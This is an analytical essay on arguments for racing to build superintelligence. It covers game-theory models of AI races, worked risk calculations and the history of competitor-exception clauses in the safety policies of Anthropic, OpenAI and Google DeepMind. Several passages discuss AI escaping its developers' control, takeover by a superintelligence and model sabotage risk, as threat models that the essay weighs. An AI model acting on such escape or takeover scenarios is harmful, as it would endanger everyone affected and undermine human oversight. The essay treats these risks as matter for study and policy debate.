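Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Late that year the head of the British team told him that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. He wrote in 1985 that some of his colleagues had stayed because they were curious about the science, some because they thought the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they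 feared that leaving might hurt their careers.

The work continued, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later said that his staff had never worked harder than in the months between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the project had a huge workforce and new purposes. Ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to go on, but it was a different argument from the one that had persuaded Rotblat, and it needed its own defence. In November, Rotblat's colleagues could also fairly urge caution because the evidence from Strasbourg might be incomplete, but that reason no longer held after Allied troops captured the German scientists and their failed reactor in the spring.

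The Manhattan Project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole key information from it. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design. Anyone who makes a race argument today should therefore say in advance what evidence would show that the race was over and who would have the authority to stop the work.

### Whether losing is worse than the danger of winning

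For a time, some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to a 1959 account that Katzke and Futerman quote, Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of humanity. Calculations then persuaded the physicists that the atmosphere would not burn, but no one has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

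A permanent AI-backed dictatorship might be grave enough to pass even a narrow test. Primoratz left enslavement off his list of moral disasters because enslaved people can hope to be freed. People under this dictatorship would have much less hope of that if machines replaced the guards and soldiers who might one day refuse orders. But an AI that escaped human control and killed everyone would be at least as grave a threat, because it would leave no hope.

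Katzke and Futerman argue that these dangers arise together. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The system would then have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation and improve too quickly for other countries to catch up. But rapid improvement would also leave little time to learn how to control the system, which could defeat any army, including its owner's. A rival that saw this advantage coming would have reason to attack first. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

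This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a single winner, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against Anthropic, which says that the competition has no finish line. But without one, a country that falls a few months behind can recover, so its position is less like Britain's in 1940. The race argument is inconsistent if it treats the prize as total dominance to show that we must win, but as a modest advantage to show that winning is safe.

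Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could speed up the use of AI in nuclear decisions and make fighting more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. They add that war may not follow, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, a race is less likely to start a war, but winning it is also worth less.

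Governments may weigh the dangers differently from the people they put at risk. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will build one, because building carries the smaller risk.

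Someone who cares only about human survival would weigh the risks differently. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of whatever it built, American restraint would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 2. Restraint would leave the risk unchanged only if China's chance of losing control were 50 per cent.

### How close the rival is

Nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened a good deal since then, and Anthropic expects AI that transforms society by 2028. But even if the technology is close, it doesn't follow that a rival is about to win the race to build it.

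American companies are ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. It also cited an analysis of chipmakers' plans that projected that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Anthropic wants the government to restrict chip sales to its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in how people see the gap. But if it had wanted to frighten Congress, it would have had reason to describe the lead as smaller.

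The lead in test scores has looked much less secure. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This is consistent with a lead of several months, because scores can converge as both countries' models approach the top of a test, even if one country gets there half a year earlier. Neither figure covers models that companies have not released.

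In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best AI model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons. A government that claims an emergency should be able to name that capability.

It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, and quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. Anthropic, by contrast, points to tens of billions of dollars in Chinese state investment and to Chinese laboratories that copy the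 abilities of American models by training on their answers. The evidence fits a determined competitor better than a government racing for world domination. But companies could still build something dangerous while only trying to make useful products.

A country that is several months ahead resembles Britain during Churchill's Norwegian plan more than Britain after the fall of France. Defenders of racing can reply that waiting until the last minute may be too late, because a rival whose AI has begun to improve itself could pull away within weeks. That risk is a good reason to keep a lead, but it also makes the existing lead useful. Aschenbrenner himself wanted the United States to have a lead it could "cash in" for time to make AI safe. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China. Even someone who accepts that limit does not need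 to cut safeguards while a lead remains.

### What the ticking bomb leaves out

Unlike the police in the ticking-bomb case, who did not build the bomb, an AI developer that cuts its safeguards to win the race makes its own system more dangerous. This raises the risk of the kind of disaster it says it wants to prevent.

The AI race also differs from the ticking bomb case in who would be harmed. Steinhoff and McMahan defend torturing a bomber on the ground that his own wrongdoing has made him liable to it. Nearly everyone whom an AI disaster would harm has done no such wrong, and most of them live in neither the United States nor China. If the disaster would kill everyone, each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. A developer can't justify imposing this risk as self-defence against the victims, and would have to argue that it is the lesser evil while accepting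 that the victims' rights still apply.

The developer's case is stronger in one respect. Torture and the raids on German housing could succeed only by making people suffer, but a company that skips a safety test gains nothing from an accident. Skipping the test is more like bombing a factory beside a town. Walzer expects the attacker in that case to accept some extra risk to spare the bystanders, and by the same standard a developer should accept some risk of losing the race.

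Finally, unlike a ticking bomb, a rival can respond to what the other side does. Chinese officials could fear an American victory for the same reasons that American officials fear a Chinese one, and could cite American calls for lasting military superiority as evidence. Therefore, if an argument lets one side relax its safeguards, the other side can use it too, and the result depends on what both do.

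### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears that the other will. Both games can end in a race, but enough trust will prevent one in an assurance game.

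They illustrate the assurance game with payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if:

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is above about 11 per cent (one-ninth), so inspectors could be far from perfect. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident of the other's restraint. If it were 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

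Katzke and Futerman assign a low payoff to racing alone because they think the winner would probably face war, loss of control or a coup. A president who believes the winner will prevail over its rival would assign a much higher one. So evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence can change which game the two governments think they are playing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a less hopeful case, in which countries race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This could happen, for example, if a country is sure its rival will launch a dangerous system anyway. The catastrophe is then about equally likely whatever the country does, so a larger catastrophe wouldn't change its decision. Fear of disaster restrains a country only if it believes its restraint would make disaster less likely.

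### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an early mathematical model of an AI race to examine how many precautions competing teams would take. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

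A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By cutting its safety slightly, a team improves its chance of winning, and it gains more from this when enmity is high. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

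*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and maximum enmity, *s* is one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to zero, while having five teams at maximum enmity raises it to 80 per cent. A larger *µ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

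Knowing more can make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, if each team knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks. The chance is also about 67 per cent if each team knows the other's capability as well, because the leader takes risks when its competitor is close behind.

These teams choose once and cannot make agreements or react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, it can be stable for both to race or for both to slow down, as in an assurance game. Faster progress on safety and greater concern for the future make it easier to sustain the slowdown.

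*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which a high enough danger rules out endless racing and hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Secrecy reduces the danger in the 2013 model but increases it once firms can react to each other, because a firm can't reward restraint it can't see. The newer result is more useful for governments that hope to reach an agreement.

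### An example with numbers

The case for relaxing safeguards can look convincing as long as the rival does nothing. Suppose there is a 5 per cent risk of disaster if we lead carefully, 15 per cent if we lead carelessly and 30 per cent if the rival leads. These figures are invented. If we keep our safeguards, we have an even chance of leading, so the total risk is:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

If we relax them, we lead nine times in ten:

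0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30% = 16.5%

Relaxing appears to make the world slightly safer. But the rival may relax its safeguards too. Its risk then rises to 40 per cent and the odds of leading return to even:

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 27.5%

Relaxing reduces the risk by one percentage point if the rival doesn't respond and raises it by ten if it does. It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a response is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

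This calculation counts only disasters. The table also includes the possibility that the rival wins, keeps control of its AI and uses it to oppress people. Each score is the chance of a disaster plus the chance that the rival wins without one, with the second chance multiplied by how bad that win would be compared with a disaster.

| A rival's victory without a disaster is | Keep safeguards | Relax, and the rival does not | Both relax | Relaxing is worthwhile if the chance of a response is below |
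|---|---|---|---|---|
| no worse than our own | 17.5 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 9% |
| one-tenth as bad as a disaster | 21.0 | 17.2 | 30.5 | 29% |
| half as bad | 35.0 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 67% |
| equally bad | 52.5 | 23.5 | 57.5 | 85% |

People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about racing. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be half as bad as a disaster can reasonably favour relaxing unless the rival is quite likely to respond. But if a response is certain, relaxing is the worse choice in every row.

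The example also strongly favours the race argument, because it assumes that relaxing safeguards raises our chance of leading from 50 per cent to 90. Astral Codex Ten estimates that current safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. That is one writer's rough figure, so suppose it is several times too low and relaxing safeguards raises our chance of leading to 55 per cent. Even if a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster and the rival never responds, the score worsens from 52.5 to 53.25, because the small gain in our chance of leading does not offset making our own AI three times as dangerous.

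Abiri attacks the same premise. He argues that giving up safety rules to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot and a faster country is a safer one. He denies all three. He cites the shrinking gap in test scores as evidence that leads don't last. Defenders of racing can reply that a country with a short lead could lose it by pausing for a few months. But that country would also gain little from the extra speed if its rivals soon caught up.

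His claim that good rules often help innovation is less certain. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and the way car makers adapted to emission limits may be a poor guide to what happens when a laboratory has to delay a model for six months of tests. Even without this claim, the race argument fails if the delay is small compared with the lead.

### What one developer adds

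A company may reply that it cannot influence whether two countries race, and can only decide whether to take part. The 2013 model shows how a company's claim to add little risk can be true but misleading. With *µ* = 1, maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent with five teams and 75 per cent with four, so each of the five adds only 5 percentage points. But a single team would take full precautions, so the entire 80 per cent risk comes from competition among the five.

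Amodei argues that if one team's withdrawal would barely reduce the danger, its managers may do more good by staying and changing how the others behave. He supports this with his experience of hiring. He says that when new recruits turned down other companies and explained which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, those companies soon became more interested in the practices.

He admits that being in front gives a company more influence but "also accelerates the field". It is hard to say which effect has been larger, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and then founded Anthropic. The new laboratory was more cautious, but it was also another competitor.

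Even if Amodei is right, his argument can't justify cutting safeguards. He thinks his company lowers the total risk because it is more careful than its rivals and they copy it. If it becomes less careful, it loses the reason to believe its presence helps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) similarly concludes that leaving AI to authoritarian powers would be dangerous, but building it too fast would be reckless.

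### What defence requires

The defence argument is the most convincing of the three because it can be true whoever is ahead. A hospital with a security flaw in its software needs it fixed before a criminal finds it, and the Firefox engineers show that AI can help. But a defender needs a tool that works reliably and doesn't obey an intruder, and weaker safeguards can make the tool worse at both.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led people to accept military AI that would fail ordinary safety engineering standards, and that adversaries will exploit its faults. The paper contrasts this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped to build the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and supported its use. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause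 no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. If the disaster in the earlier example meant everyone's death within a year, even a careful leader's 5 per cent risk would be 500 times that limit.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since a power station doesn't defend a country against its rivals, and a country may accept more risk from a weapon it needs. But Starr's example does show that people once set limits on a dangerous technology during an arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West add that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and elected governments should decide whether the public will bear it.

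### What else would reduce the danger

In the example with invented numbers, relaxing safeguards lowered the risk from 17.5 per cent to 16.5 at best. Other measures could achieve the same reduction without making American AI more dangerous. If the United States kept its safeguards and slowed its rival enough to raise its own chance of leading from 50 per cent to 54, the risk would also be 16.5 per cent. The result would be the same if the rival's risk of disaster fell from 30 per cent to 28 instead.

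Restricting sales of advanced chips is one way to slow a rival. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The restrictions may also make China feel more threatened, but they don't require an American company to skip any tests.

A country can help make a rival's AI safer by sharing what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues recommend the same approach to AI. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a country would have to choose what to share.

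An agreement to slow down would do more but is harder to reach. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could verify one, because a superintelligence project would need enormous, easily visible data centres. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or across many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore provide safety only for some years, though even a few could be enough to improve methods of controlling such systems.

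In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But within a week President Trump had rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

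A company cannot negotiate with Beijing, so it may reasonably take the lack of a treaty as given. A government has less excuse, because it can try to negotiate one. If it has refused to try, it can't claim that racing is its last resort.

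## How AI safety policies make exceptions for competitors

A company that cannot stop a race can still decide in advance what it will do if a rival ignores safety. Three leading AI developers address this in their safety frameworks, usually with a competitor exception, a clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards when rivals do not match them. Because the clause sets out an emergency argument before the emergency, readers can check what the company thinks it would have to prove to use it.

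### From a rogue state to a careless rival

In September 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Scaling means making models more capable, for instance by training them with more computing power. Under such a policy, a developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises to stop scaling until it has adequate safeguards against them.

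METR added an exception that would let a developer continue scaling if it thought reckless rivals were creating an unacceptable danger by carrying on. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways to prevent that danger, such as pressing for regulation. It would also have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few managers would want to tell their customers that, so they would have a good reason to look for alternatives first.

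Anthropic (2023) had published its own policy a week earlier, with advice from METR. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the security and testing that each level required. Anthropic would pause if it became able to build models before it could meet the requirements for them. It also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause".

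The exception was in a passage about amending the policy. Anthropic said it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor, like a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI would also have to be useful in stopping that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case as far as it could.

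This is close to Walzer's supreme emergency, since the danger has to be both terrible and imminent. But Anthropic did not require the exception to be a last resort, and it did not give the governments a veto.

In a footnote to the same document, Anthropic refused to make an exception for ordinary competition. It said it might relax a safeguard if defences improved or if dangerous information became easy to find elsewhere. But it would not take into account what other companies' models could do, because that might lead to a "race to the bottom". If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

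Thirteen months later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included a different exception, in a new footnote numbered 18. It applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and the rival's actions posed "a serious risk for the world". One threshold was a model's ability to give serious help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wanted to make a biological or nuclear weapon. Under the exception, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding only a little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The same words appear as footnote 17 in version 2.2, from May 2025.

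The 2023 clause applied only if the other party was clearly a bad actor and catastrophe was imminent. Under the 2024 footnote, the other party could be an ordinary company, and it was enough that it would soon cross a threshold. The footnote also dropped the requirements that Anthropic consult governments before acting and expect its AI to help stop anyone.

Anthropic attached a list of the most notable changes to version 2.0. The list covers details such as how often the company would test its models, but not the new exception, which a reader could find only by comparing the two versions.

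The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a vaguer exception. The company recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Whether the company adopts them itself may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI was more precise when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It may lower its safeguards against a particular danger if another developer releases a system that poses that danger without comparable protection. But OpenAI set itself four conditions:

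1. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that lowering its safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The fourth condition prevents a downward spiral that Anthropic's footnote allowed. If two developers both had that footnote and one lowered its safeguards because of a reckless third company, the other could cite either company and go even lower. The first could then do the same. Under OpenAI's rule, neither could go below the other, but both could still lower their safeguards until they were only slightly safer than the reckless company.

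### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026). It wrote that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

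The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that even a well-funded state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to finish some ambitious security projects, log and analyse all important development work, and test its models systematically. The company says it cannot guarantee by itself that such advanced AI will be safe.

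The old commitment to pause is gone. In its place is an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. As of July 2026, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), there were three:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
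- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI was making the whole field advance about twice as fast.

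The most important case, in which a careless rival is close behind, falls between the first two promises. Anthropic does not have a clear lead, and not every competitor is safe, so neither promise applies. When neither applies, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, but it does not have to. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic could claim an exception in this case. It no longer needs one because it has made no promise that covers the case.

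The second promise does not bind Anthropic if even one relevant competitor fails to take strong precautions. If there are five such competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of taking them, all five will do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even then, the promise would bind Anthropic only if it had strong evidence about all five, and companies keep much of their security secret. Doubt about a competitor's safety therefore removes the duty to pause under the new appendix, whereas in 2023 doubt about a model's safety was a reason to pause.

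Anthropic did add some protections. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what others already create, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve the report only with the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to demand an outside review.

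The table compares the clauses. Its last row describes the situation in which Anthropic has no duty to delay.

| Clause | Trigger | Imminence | Last resort | Publicity | Outside judge | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Rivals create an unacceptable danger | Not specified | Yes | Developer says its own scaling is no longer safe | None | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is likely to cause a global catastrophe | The catastrophe is imminent | Not required | Public case, as far as possible | Governments advise but have no veto | None |
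| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival without equivalent safeguards poses a serious risk | Rival has crossed a threshold or soon will | Not required | Company acknowledges the overall risk | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Not specified | Not required | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | The release has happened | Not required | Company announces the change | None | None |
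| Anthropic, July 2026 | No clear lead, and no strong evidence that all close rivals are safe | Rival has a comparable model or soon will | Not required | Regular report compares rivals and states Anthropic's own risk | Reviewers may comment but have no veto | None, though each new report revisits the decision |

### When a rival's carelessness makes a safeguard pointless

Anthropic's 2024 footnote took for granted that its own contribution to the danger would be small. Whether that is true depends on the danger.

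If a rival releases an unguarded model to the public that explains how to make a biological weapon, a terrorist whom Anthropic's model refuses can use the rival's instead. If the two models are equally helpful, Anthropic's refusals protect hardly anyone, and its managers can fairly ask whether they are worth the trouble they cause honest biologists.

The danger that an AI escapes its developer's control works differently, because each company's AI is a separate source of it. Suppose that the rival's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, while ours has a 1 per cent chance with safeguards and 10 per cent without. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two risks as independent. If we keep our safeguards, the chance of at least one disaster is:

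1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 10.9%

If we drop them, it is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

The rival is equally reckless in both cases, but dropping our safeguards nearly doubles the total risk. Someone could still argue that we should drop them to win the race, as discussed in the previous section, but that is a different argument from claiming that we add little risk.

A competitor exception should therefore apply only to the safeguards that a rival has made pointless. OpenAI's second condition would limit the exception in this way if the company applied it honestly, since dropping controls on its own AI would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's 2024 footnote covered all the required safeguards together, but its current reports assess each kind of threat separately, which should make an overly broad exception easier to notice.

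### A wider exception or a better promise

Critics of version 3.0 accused Anthropic of breaking faith with people who had relied on its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset and defended the change under his own name in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), on the day it took effect. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to keep himself from steering towards the Sirens.

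Karnofsky's defence is correct about the versions from October 2024 onwards. It fits the 2023 version poorly. The only such warning there concerned a global catastrophe, and Anthropic refused to use other companies' models as an excuse. His account is also hard to reconcile with version 3.0, in which Anthropic says that its previous policy had promised acceptable safety "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Footnote 17 of that policy made an exception for cases where they did not.

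The timing gives the critics some support, because Anthropic rewrote its promises when the old ones were starting to require more of it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold of being able to do all the work of a junior researcher. But according to Anthropic (2026), ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed the threshold, the old promises would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals.

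That does not prove bad faith, because people often discover that a promise is badly designed when they first have to prepare to keep it. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, which a company trying only to avoid work would probably not have done.

One can also reasonably argue that the old promise was a bad one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause for as long as it took to build the safeguards the most capable models would need, though nobody knew what those safeguards would be or what they would cost. If less careful companies had used that time to overtake it, the pause might have done little for safety. A company that expects to abandon such a promise under pressure does better to say so beforehand.

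On this view, Anthropic no longer accepts premise 1, that the rule is sound, so version 3.0 is not an emergency argument. Anthropic thinks a promise to pause unilaterally was the wrong rule, but it still has to show that the new rule is better. Pointing to a dangerous rival is not enough, since the 2023 policy already had a clause for the worst kind of rival.

In 2024 Anthropic widened an emergency exception in its safety policy to cover ordinary competitors, and left this out of its list of notable changes. In 2026, by contrast, it argued openly for a different policy, and the new reports give outsiders information they did not have before. But it replaced a duty to stop mainly with a duty to explain, and a company can explain its reasons well and still do something dangerous.

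The critics' complaint about trust holds even if Anthropic was right to change the policy, because other people make plans around a promise like this one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Employees may have joined Anthropic, and rivals may have copied its policy, because they believed it would pause. If Anthropic makes another firm commitment, they will reasonably ask what would make it change its mind again.

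### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January, a step that resembled the old policy. The company had decided to require better security and better alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He said that no accident or security breach had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

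Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. No rival had agreed to do the same, and he described the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it was willing to give up half of that lead. The delay fits poorly with the view that version 3.0 tells a careful developer not to stop unless others do. It fits the text better, because Anthropic had added a clarification in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. But the clarification did not commit Anthropic to pausing, and another chief executive could decide differently.

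The delay may also have mattered less than it sounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in his group's model, the delay shifted the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns in the next model when training starts.

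Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it to improve later ones. Lifland's group expects this wait to matter more than the training delay because, although it is shorter, it would apply again to each new generation of models. The group estimates that if the rule applied throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make such waits 60 to 90 days long. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

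Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check what it gave up. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by StanislavKrym (2026), one reader asked whether the company might have just finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next task, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators nearly the same access as its staff, and these evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

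Critics disagree with Amodei about how much caution is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's racing encourages other companies to race, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. If they are right about that, the Chinese threat is not yet a reason to use a competitor exception.

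Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks they should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing the race. This is also an exception for competitors, but like METR's, it requires people to try the alternatives first. Under Anthropic's appendix, the promise to delay ends when the company loses its lead. That would allow a pause of months at most, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

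### A limit that everyone accepts

If all developers accepted the same limits, they would need competitor exceptions much less. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A single number would be easier to compare than a long argument about safety. But later training can make a model much better at acting in the world without improving its predictions as much, so a developer might stay within the limit and still build something dangerous.

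OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea the day Amodei announced his delay. Their plan, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), would require laboratories to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. The limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

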